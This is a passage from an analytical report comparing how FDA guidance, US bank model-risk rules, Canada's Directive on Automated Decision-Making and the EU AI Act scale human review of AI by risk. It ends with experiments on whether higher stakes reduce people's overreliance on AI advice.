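The FDA gives two hypothetical drugs as examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to predict, from lab values and other patient data, which participants are at low risk, and to send them home. The model's prediction alone will determine who goes home, so its influence is high. The consequence of an error is also high, because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

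Drug B is an injectable medicine in vials that hold several doses. An AI system uses images to check the volume in every vial. A wrong volume can lead to medication errors, for example when staff can't draw out the amount on the label, so the consequence is again high. But before releasing each batch, the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials. The FDA therefore rates the AI system's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

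An AI error about Drug B harms a patient only if the release test also misses it. A rule based on stakes alone would ignore this difference and treat the two drugs alike. The checking formula from the previous section can account for a later test in the same way. If that test takes little time and catches nine errors in ten, the average loss from an error falls from 6,000 minutes to about 600, and the best checking time in the earlier table falls from 20.5 minutes to 8.9.

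The release test is more likely to catch widespread faults than isolated ones. Suppose the manufacturer measures 30 vials in each batch (the FDA's example does not give a number). If a bad nozzle underfills one vial in ten, the test has a 4% chance of missing the problem. If the fault affects one vial in a thousand, the chance is 97%. For isolated faults, the AI system is in effect the only check, so "low influence" understates its role.

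The other evidence must also be able to show that the AI system is wrong. If someone enters the wrong target volume for Drug B, and the cameras and the release test both use it, they will pass the same bad vials. An office has the same problem when a manager's supposedly independent review of a briefing relies on the same AI summary its author used.

The FDA requires a company to rate the consequence of a wrong decision without regard to how it uses the AI model. The release test for Drug B therefore counts only once, lowering the model's influence but not the consequence. This seems right, since a badly filled vial is just as dangerous to the patient who gets it, however many tests it passed.

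Like Tiulkanov's chart, this risk rating leaves out the error rate. The company deals with that afterwards, when it plans how to show that the model is good enough, carries out the plan and documents the results. The rating determines how strong the evidence of a low error rate must be. The FDA may ask for very little information about some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model it may ask for full details of the model, its training data and its testing, and it expects the company to set stricter performance standards.

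Most of this verification happens before the model makes real decisions. For Drug A, the company would show in advance that the model very rarely sends the wrong people home, and people might not review each participant. This is efficient if the model keeps performing as it did in testing. The FDA warns that it may not, because new data can differ from the training data, and recommends continued maintenance.

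The guidance does not cover drug discovery, or uses that only make a company's work more efficient, such as drafting a submission to the FDA. The exclusion applies only if the use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Excluding drafting tools seems to depend on somebody catching their mistakes. If a chatbot leaves three serious reactions out of a summary and no employee notices, it has affected the evidence about safety. The FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure whether a use is covered.

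### Materiality in banks

Banks have had a similar policy for much longer, because they use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), traces the policy's history. The OCC, which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance in April 2011 (the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026.

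The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, tells banks to match their oversight to a model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it with figures such as the size of the loan portfolio involved. Assessing purpose takes judgment, but a model used to meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risks generally counts as riskier than one used for other things. Regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

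Suppose a bank uses one model to estimate losses on $40 billion of mortgages and another to predict how many customers will visit a branch on Friday. The mortgage model is clearly material and needs rigorous testing and review. If the bank decides that the branch model is immaterial, it may only have to keep a record of it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it matter more, such as managers starting to use its forecasts to decide which branches to close.

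Materiality is close to what this report calls stakes, but the agencies also consider a model's inherent risk. This is higher when the model is complex, rests on many assumptions or uses poor data, all of which make errors more likely. Overall risk includes both, so the bank guidance is closer than the FDA's matrix to the checking formula, which multiplies error rate by stakes. The guidance doesn't use numbers, and it leaves each bank to decide how risky a complex model of a small portfolio is.

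A bank's main safeguard is validation, which it normally carries out before first using a model. Reviewers check whether the design, data and assumptions make sense, and compare the model's outputs with what happened. If a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 3.5% do, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it. The bank keeps monitoring the model while it is in use, because customers, products and markets change. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

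Validation tests a model across many cases and can miss a mistake in a single one. A loan model that predicts defaults accurately on average may still be badly wrong about one applicant if someone mistyped that person's income. The agencies address this only indirectly, by advising users to understand a model's limits and to supplement its outputs with other information.

The agencies also want banks to consider models together. Several models may rely on the same data or assumption and go wrong at the same time, even if each looks minor by itself. An individual employee can hardly judge this risk, because it requires knowing which models everyone else in the bank is using.

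### Generative AI and the examiners' framework

SR 26-2 covers conventional statistical models and AI, except for generative AI and AI agents, which a footnote excludes because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies add that a bank's general risk management should guide its controls on anything outside the guidance. The guidance therefore covers a formula that scores loan applicants but not a chatbot that summarises an applicant's file for a loan officer, even though an invented missed payment in the summary could lead the officer to refuse the loan.

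In April the agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on the subject, and in July a consultancy's briefing, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described the request as planned. By June, regulators had already begun to ask about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

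The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued in November, is a framework for the agency's own examiners that applies mainly to generative AI and agents. An executive order has federal agencies use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

A bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. The OCC suggests rating each use of AI by its consequences, how much the system can do without a person, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees draft internal documents. This approach is useful because a bank could easily put its most advanced model through a long review and overlook an old script that has permission to move money.

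According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the other factors include whether the bank can reverse a decision and which systems the AI can reach. The framework distinguishes between a person who approves each output before use and a person who watches the system and can step in. The choice between them may also depend on the number of outputs. A bank can ask an employee to approve 20 large payments a day, but an employee who has to approve 5,000 small ones will probably stop reading them.

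According to the same summary, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. A good average can hide a few expensive mistakes. An agent that handles 99.9% of payments correctly could lose a bank more than one that handles 99% correctly, if its rare errors fall on the largest transfers.

### Who can overrule a low rating

In both industries, the organisation that wants to use the AI makes the first judgment about its risk. A drug company proposes a risk rating to the FDA, and a bank decides which of its models are material. Inside the organisation, the people who know a tool best are usually the ones who built it or want to use it, and a low risk rating lets them launch sooner. Much like the worker who bears 60 of the 600 minutes, they bear only part of the loss if the tool is wrong.

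A team can get a low rating without lying by describing a tool as "drafting only" when busy colleagues send the drafts on unread, or by counting a later review as independent evidence when the reviewer sees only the AI output. It can also argue that its tool isn't a model. SR 26-2 excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, although a mistake in such software can also lose a great deal of money.

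The FDA's procedure makes some of these claims easier to test. A company has to state what other evidence it will use, so an official can ask how large the release sample for Drug B is and what faults it would miss. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the rating and the testing plan with it early. Because the FDA also decides whether to approve the drug, a company has good reason not to propose a rating that officials will reject. This outside check is weaker for systems that monitor side effects after a drug is on sale, because companies generally keep the records for those systems themselves and show them to the FDA on request, for example during an inspection.

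Banks rely more on people inside the organisation. The Federal Reserve says that sound management of model risk includes "effective challenge", or critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get changes made. Reviewers need all three. For example, a junior analyst may see that a model is unsound but lack the standing to stop its launch.

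The 2026 guidance does not require a separate validation department. The agencies write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organizes its risk management staff. They do tell banks to look out for conflicts of interest between model developers and validators. Internal auditors, where involved, generally judge whether the whole process works without repeating the validation. Small banks may find this flexibility sensible, but it also makes it easier for a developer's friendly colleague to serve as the independent reviewer.

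Independent reviewers gain little from an early launch and may be blamed for a failure, so they may ask for more testing than a model needs. In the previous section's examples, too much checking usually did less harm than too little, so it is better to err toward more testing. But too much testing can make review so slow that teams stop reporting their tools.

An outsider can fairly easily confirm some of the facts behind a rating. A bank knows the size of its mortgage portfolio, and its access settings show whether an agent can start a payment. Confirming that an employee reviews each output is much harder, because the employee's click looks the same after ten minutes of review as after two seconds. A rating that relies on human review is therefore less reliable than one that relies on the agent having no access to the payment system.

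Outside pressure on a bank's rating is limited. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The November framework does not bind banks either. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it. In August, the OCC (2026) announced changes meant to focus its supervision on the most significant risks and violations. An examiner may well question a bank that has put a payment agent in its lowest tier, but the low rating by itself breaks no rule in SR 26-2 or the November framework.

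## Two laws that set human review by risk: Canada and the European Union

In Canada and the European Union, unlike in US banking, a system's risk rating legally determines how much human review it must have. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. The EU's AI Act covers companies and public bodies across the economy, although its duties on human oversight don't apply yet.

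The Canadian directive is a binding government policy, not an act of Parliament. It comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees federal administration, and took effect in April 2019. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these as decisions under legal powers that affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. Examples include refusing a work permit and approving an unemployment benefit.

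The directive applies even when an official makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, updated in June 2025, includes systems that only give the official a score, a recommendation or a summary of the client's file. It excludes a summary of a news article for colleagues, even if the same AI tool writes it. The directive covers any kind of technology, even a hand-written set of rules, if it replaces an official's judgment. It applies to about 97 institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency.

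### How Canada turns answers into a level

A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it starts to design a system and again before the system goes into use, and it publishes the final results. In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions measure risk and 41 measure what the department has done to reduce it.

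Some of the risk questions are about stakes. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists four possible answers for how reversible a decision's effects are, and four for how long they could last, from brief to perpetual. Departments also rate the possible effects on rights, health and income, and the harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. Other questions cover, for example, how hard the algorithm is to explain and how sensitive its data are.

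The risk answers are worth up to 169 points, and the department's score as a percentage of 169 determines the level. The mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of these (62 points) has its risk score reduced by 15%.

The table shows the four levels, with the duties from the directive's April 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Likely impact of a decision | Expert review of the system | Who makes the final decision |
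|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | None | The system can |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | The system can |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | A person must |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A person must |

The most important change comes at Level III. From that level up, a person must make every final decision, and the department must set specific points at which people intervene along the way. At Levels I and II, nobody has to look at an individual decision before it takes effect. A Level III system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board.

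The government has since revised the directive. The draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the division between Levels II and III but described the reviewer's job more fully. At Levels III and IV, people would review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to overrule the system.

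One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning tool for managing work on claims for employment insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. On an older version of the questionnaire, the tool scored 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation. The mitigation score earned no deduction, so the final score stayed at 30, which put the tool in Level I. At that level, the directive required no expert review or public notice and allowed the tool to work without a person in each decision.

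That rating may well be right, but it relies partly on claimants noticing mistakes. Officers recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it, and someone who notices that an error is costing them $40 a week probably will. But someone who trusts the payment could go on losing money for months.

A higher risk score doesn't necessarily mean that a person must take part in each decision. Canada's immigration department gave a workflow tool 52 points for risk, which put it in Level II (IRCC, 2023). The directive required at least one expert to review the system, but it didn't require a person to make the final decisions.

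A department can do more than the minimum. IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* describes tools that can approve an applicant's eligibility for a work permit in routine cases. An officer then checks whether the applicant is still admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. If a tool doesn't approve eligibility, an officer can still approve it after a review. A wrong refusal is much worse for the applicant than a wrong approval, so this design directs officers' time to the cases where an error would hurt the applicant most. It sorts cases by the consequences of an error within a single use, which one level for the whole system can't do.

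### When the score and the stakes disagree

The descriptions of the levels are mostly about how serious and lasting a decision's effects are, but the score includes much else. The questions about the type of decision and its impact are worth at most 60 of the 169 points, or about 36%. A system that scored the maximum on both and nothing elsewhere would be in Level II, which doesn't require a person to make the final decision. In practice, a system that could ruin someone's life would almost certainly also score points for sensitive data or a complex algorithm. But it would need about 26 more points to reach Level III, and those points have little to do with how much harm a wrong decision does.

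The deduction for mitigation can also move a system to a lower level. Suppose a system scores 95 points for risk, or 56%, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to about 81, or 48%, which is Level II. This makes sense if the mitigation prevents errors, but a department also earns points for consulting people and protecting their privacy, which are worthwhile but don't make the system's decisions more accurate. The FDA's draft guidance, by comparison, doesn't let safeguards lower the rating for the consequence of a wrong decision.

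None of the risk questions in the 2025 text directly covers the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. Departments must test and monitor their systems at every level, so they should learn this share, but it doesn't determine whether a person makes the final decision. A person must make the final decision for a Level III system that is wrong in one case in 10,000, but not for a Level II system that is wrong in one case in ten.

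If the department doesn't know the answer to a question, the instructions are to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but incautious for risk questions. A department that doesn't know how long a decision's effects could last would have to record them as brief. In Lijo's model, underestimating risk is usually worse than overestimating it, so choosing the highest score for unknown risks would seem wiser.

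### Europe's list of high-risk uses

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses lists rather than a points system. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Each entry is fairly specific. The employment entry, for example, includes tools that filter job applications, but not every tool a personnel department might use. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery, can be high-risk under a separate part of the Act.

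The EU list can leave out a use in which an error would do serious harm. It includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. If a bank's fraud detector wrongly freezes an account on the day the rent is due, the customer may be in more trouble than someone who can't get a store card. Canada's directive lists estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent as an example of what it covers, but it applies only when a federal department does this as part of a decision about someone.

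The provider, which is the company or other body that develops the system and puts it on the market, makes the first judgment about whether it is high-risk. What counts is the purpose the provider intends for it. Article 6(3) then allows the provider to exempt a system on the list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

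- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents or finding duplicate applications.
- It improves something that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
- It looks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing the earlier judgment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files or translating the first documents in a case.

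The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. A tool that ranks job candidates by predicted performance therefore stays high-risk, even if its provider calls the ranking preparatory.

The exemption is similar to the FDA's idea of model influence, because a system that contributes little to a decision can do little harm through it. But "preparatory" describes when a task happens, and early mistakes can have large effects. Suppose an asylum seeker writes that soldiers arrested her brother in 2019, and an AI tool that only translates and makes no recommendations gives the year as 2016. At the interview she says 2019. The official, who can't read the original, may decide that she has changed her story and reject her claim.

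### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

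Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. An employer with 3,000 applications could let an AI system filter them while a recruiter watches for problems and reviews a sample. Whether that is enough would depend on the risks. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also separately limits some fully automated decisions. If such a system were in Level III in Canada, a person would have to make all 3,000 decisions. Compliance with the Canadian rule is easier to check, but the European rule gives organizations more freedom to use reviewers' time where it is most useful.

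Article 14 is much more exact about remote biometric identification, which includes comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. According to the Act's preamble, this is because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person, who might be arrested for looking like somebody else. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate.

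Suppose cameras in a railway station scan 100,000 people, and the system wrongly matches one person in 1,000. About 100 people are at risk of a wrongful stop. If one officer reviews the matches and wrongly confirms 20% of the false ones, police stop 20 of those people. If a second officer is equally reliable and judges independently, the number falls to four. If the second officer sees the first one's verdict and nearly always agrees with it, the number stays close to 20, so it matters that the officers check separately. A second check also means that police miss more correct matches. If each officer rejects 10% of them, two officers judging independently miss 19% instead of 10%.

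EU or national lawmakers can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate. The Act's strictest review duty may therefore not apply in areas where a wrong match could do the most damage.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

Providers originally had to meet these requirements from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed the deadline in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the EU published the law on July 24, 2026 and that it entered into force three days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

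Despite the delay, August 2, 2026 remains the Act's general date of application, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes. Some new prohibitions took effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Organisations must also support AI literacy among staff who use these systems.

The EU's standards bodies can use the extra time to finish technical standards for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the law will presume that a provider who follows the published standards has met the matching obligations. Article 14 has no track record yet, so any evidence about how well it will work has to come from human review elsewhere.

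### The same legal answer in two classes

In legal research, these classes can be a poor guide to the stakes of a single answer. Annex III includes AI systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, but not systems intended to help lawyers do research for clients.

Suppose a judge and a lawyer ask the same AI system how long an injured worker has to sue, and it answers three years when the correct answer is two. If the judge relies on the answer, lawyers in the case can point out the mistake, and a higher court may be able to correct it. If the lawyer relies on it, the client may miss the deadline and permanently lose the right to sue before anyone else checks the answer. The lawyer's error could easily do more harm, yet only a tool intended for the judge is high-risk under the Act. Under the rule of thumb, both should look up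 the deadline.

There are good reasons to regulate the judge's tool more strictly. A judge has public power over people who can't choose a different judge. A lawyer has professional duties, and a client who loses a case through the lawyer's carelessness may be able to claim compensation. A flaw in a tool that many courts use could also affect thousands of cases. But none of this makes the answer a lawyer gets from a tool less worth checking. The risk classes determine the duties of providers and organisations, not the reliability of an answer, so a lawyer would be wrong to take "not high-risk" to mean "safe to rely on".

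The opposite mismatch is also possible, since a judge's research tool remains high-risk even when someone uses it to find a street name, where an error may not matter at all. General chatbots complicate this further because the class depends on intended purpose. The provider may not intend the chatbot for courts, but a judge can still ask it about the deadline.

Canada's directive binds only federal departments, so it doesn't cover a lawyer in private practice. Within a department, whether it applies depends on what the research is for. The government's scope guide excludes research and drafting that don't affect anyone's rights or interests, but includes a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. The directive therefore applies when an official asks the chatbot about immigration law while deciding whether to refuse an applicant, but not when the official asks the same question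 for a background paper, even if the chatbot gives the same answer.

The Canadian distinction is closer to the rule of thumb because it depends on how someone will use the answer. But the department can't know in advance whether an official will copy a paragraph from the background paper into a refusal letter.

### What fixed tiers are good for

Fixed tiers help people who build and buy AI systems learn their duties before they spend much money. A company that makes software for ranking job candidates knows it will need to design for human oversight, and doesn't have to guess how worried each customer's staff will be about each candidate. The planned European standards should make these duties easier to predict, but until the standards exist, companies can't fully predict what they will have to do.

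Tiers also protect people who have no say in whether anyone checks. Like the employee who bears only 60 of the 600 minutes, a benefits officer may have little reason to check, because the applicant bears nearly all the harm from a wrong refusal. The applicant can't order a review in advance, but a legal duty to review can make up for the officer's weak incentive, at least if the officer takes it seriously.

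In Canada, outsiders can inspect some of the classifications because departments publish their assessments. A journalist or an applicant's lawyer can compare a tool's score with the duties at its level. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half of the published assessments concern systems that IRCC uses. But according to the 2023 immigration assessment, the department may keep the tool's rules secret to protect the immigration system. If it does, outsiders can't test whether the assessment's answers about those rules are right.

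With a clear line between levels, small differences in score can have large effects near it. On the current questionnaire, 84 points is just under 50%, which is Level II, while 87 points is Level III. If a department makes 20,000 decisions a year and a person needs ten minutes for each, the move to Level III adds about 3,300 hours of work a year. This gives the department a strong reason to revisit its answers and find three points to remove. In Lijo's model, by comparison, the best checking time rises only gradually once checking is worthwhile at all.

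### When organisations classify themselves

In both systems, the organisation that wants to build or use the AI fills in the form or claims the exemption. Under the AI Act, a provider that uses Article 6(3) must document its reasoning and show it to national authorities on request. The authorities can overrule the provider and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. These powers deter misclassification, but an authority first has to find the system among all those that providers have decided are not high-risk.

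Organisations can also misclassify their systems unintentionally. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers about automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its main finding, that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and don't realise that they do or that they need safeguards. The ICO was applying British data protection law, not the AI Act, and 30 conversations can't show how common the problem is among all employers. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that organisations will recognise which risk tier they fall into.

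Canada's experience suggests that the quality of an assessment depends on who fills in the form. Officials told the World Privacy Forum that IT departments often ran the early assessments, and that technical staff may lack the background to judge effects on people's rights. They thought assessments improved when lawyers and subject specialists joined in. This is plausible, because a programmer may know exactly how an algorithm works but not whether a refused applicant can appeal. However, it is only the officials' impression, and comparing how different teams score the same system would provide better evidence.

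FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Timeline Shifts* (2026) reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026 and asked for comments until late June. Guidelines might settle borderline cases, such as whether duplicate detection in recruitment usually counts as a narrow procedural task. But the tool could still delete a real application because two candidates share a name.

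### Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

Even a correct classification helps only if the human review that follows works. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that it often doesn't. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and identified two problems. The evidence suggests that people can't do the job these policies give them, and the policies give governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms, since a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame that person.

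The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is strong evidence for part of this argument, that having people in the process doesn't guarantee protection. Tax authorities used an AI system to identify possible fraud, and people helped oversee it. According to *AI under supervision*, from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, this combination led to discriminatory outcomes, and the authorities wrongly asked more than 20,000 parents to repay large sums. The scandal can't show how often human review works, because cases in which an official corrects an algorithm seldom become scandals.

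A reviewer can also do harm by overruling correct decisions, which Lijo's model leaves out. Suppose a Level III system produces 10,000 recommendations a year and 200 are wrong. Officers spend ten minutes on each recommendation, or nearly 1,700 hours a year. They catch 60% of the errors, which leaves 80, but they also wrongly overrule 1% of the 9,800 correct recommendations, which adds 98. The total is 178 wrong decisions, only 22 fewer than without any review. If the officers catch just 10% of the errors, the total rises to 278, which is worse than having no review, but the law treats the officers as the same safeguard in both cases.

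Green would instead put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This process would be slow for a tool that sorts routine mail but seems reasonable for one that could take away a family's income.

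Defenders of human oversight can reply that it produces bad results when it is poorly set up. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes roughly this position in a May 2026 checklist. It writes that how well oversight works depends significantly on how it is designed and used in practice (EDPS, 2026). It recommends more formal and robust oversight for high-risk processing and allows lighter methods where the risk is lower.

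An earlier report by EDPS (2025) lists mistaken assumptions about human overseers, including that they have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system. An organisation can provide both, for example by letting officers reject a recommendation without a supervisor's permission. Another mistaken assumption, that automation doesn't influence human judgment, is harder to address. An officer who has full authority and can easily override the system may still see an application differently after reading the system's recommendation to refuse it.

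A law can also require a person in the process for reasons other than catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, share some of Green's doubts and warn against adding a person just to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses. But they also distinguish roles for that person, such as explaining a decision, taking responsibility for it or treating the people affected with dignity. An applicant may reasonably want to explain her situation to someone before losing a benefit, even if that person is no more accurate than the system. This is a good reason to include a person, but it doesn't justify counting that person's involvement as verification.

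The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, which in principle answers some of Green's criticism. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* still finds that both EU laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on making overseers part of how an organisation is run. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has explained how companies should meet the requirement or who the overseer should be. McClune also cites a report that OpenAI dismissed several contractors hired to help train its AI because they used AI to do the work. The case shows that a company can pay for human judgment and get AI output instead, though a few dismissals are weak evidence about reviewers in general.

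Green and the defenders of oversight may be closer than they seem, because both think oversight is useful only if it is well designed. They differ mainly on what an agency must prove before it can rely on a reviewer. Green's demand for evidence in advance is the stronger position for systems at Canada's Level III and above, where the law relies on a person to prevent serious harm.

Some of that evidence would be fairly easy to collect. The 2024 draft of the Canadian directive would have departments record each time a person overrules a system, along with complaints and unexpected effects, and use the findings to correct problems. These records would be useful but ambiguous. If officers overrule none of 5,000 recommendations, the system may be extremely accurate, or the officers may be approving everything without reading it. A department could find out by planting some recommendations it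 knows are wrong, as Lijo did with the AI reviewer, and counting how many the officers catch before any reach an applicant.

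## Experiments: do people rely on AI less when more is at stake?

Rules that require human review assume that reviewers check more carefully when an error would do more harm, and the rule of thumb assumes the same of everyone who uses AI. Researchers can test this by giving people AI answers, some of them wrong, and varying how much money they can win or lose. Most of these experiments measure overreliance as the share of wrong AI answers that people accept.

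Higher stakes led people to accept fewer wrong AI answers in some experiments and more in others. The effect seems to depend largely on whether participants had any way to find out that an answer was wrong.

### When the answer is easy to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran one of the earlier tests, using mazes, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain from checking, often without being aware of it, so overreliance is not an unavoidable bias. If they do, a larger reward for being right should make them accept fewer wrong answers.

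In the test, 114 people recruited online had to work out which of four exits led out of a large maze, and a simulated AI system suggested an exit. A right answer earned $0.01 in half the mazes and $0.50 in the other half. Half the participants saw only the suggestion, while the rest also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

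Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus at stake was $0.50 than when it was smaller. The estimated difference was 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), apparently in log-odds. That would mean the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about two and a half times as high with the smaller bonus. The exact size is uncertain because each participant saw only four wrong suggestions.

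The highlighted route made a much bigger difference, 2.47 on the same scale. People who had it could follow the line and check whether it crossed a wall, while the others had to solve the maze themselves. Making the check easier therefore reduced overreliance more than making the reward fifty times larger.

Other experiments in the series support this. When the AI's route appeared as written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with no route. When the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. Cook's advice to make validation easier looks sound, at least for mazes.

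### A result that reversed

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. Participants judged each of 16 reviews, saw an AI system's verdict and then judged again. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI system was wrong about roughly half of them.

Some participants received a fixed payment. Others started with a bonus and lost part of it for every mistake. Each mistake cost them $0.80 of a possible $2 in the high-stakes half of the reviews and $0.10 of a possible $1 in the low-stakes half.

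The first version of the paper, from 2024, concluded that people used advice better when the stakes were high. Participants who had misjudged a high-stakes review were more likely than people on fixed pay to switch to the AI's verdict when it was correct. But when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they were no more likely to keep their own answer. On low-stakes reviews they were less likely to keep it than people on fixed pay, perhaps because they relaxed when they saw the "low stakes" label.

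The evidence for this conclusion was weak. The differences were tiny, about 0.02 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation between the groups. Participants got 48% of the high-stakes reviews right, no better than chance. Because the AI system was wrong half the time, participants who were guessing could not improve their score by following it or ignoring it.

The bonus scheme was also flawed because it gave participants who suspected they were doing badly little reason to try hard on the later reviews. Someone who gets 48% of eight high-stakes reviews right makes about four mistakes, and the third mistake already uses up the $2.

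Haduong and Smith also ran a version in which the AI system highlighted the words that had most influenced its verdict. The advantage of high stakes was no longer statistically significant, and participants with low-stakes reviews again gave in to wrong advice more often than people on fixed pay. Highlighting a word such as "is" doesn't help a reader find out whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel, and may just make the verdict look better supported.

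In February 2025, Haduong and Smith revised the paper and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that payment pressure mostly made people's use of advice worse, although people spent about 40% longer on their first decisions. The first version reported on 161 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, after the researchers rejected about 75% of submissions for problems such as failed attention checks. The revised version reported on 302 people from Prolific, a similar site, and added time pressure.

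The recruitment site, the sample and the types of pressure all changed between the two versions, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered. The simplest explanation is that the original improvement was due to chance. The later version deserves more weight because its sample was larger, but neither suggests that a threatened bonus is enough to make people use AI advice well.

### Slower decisions without better checking

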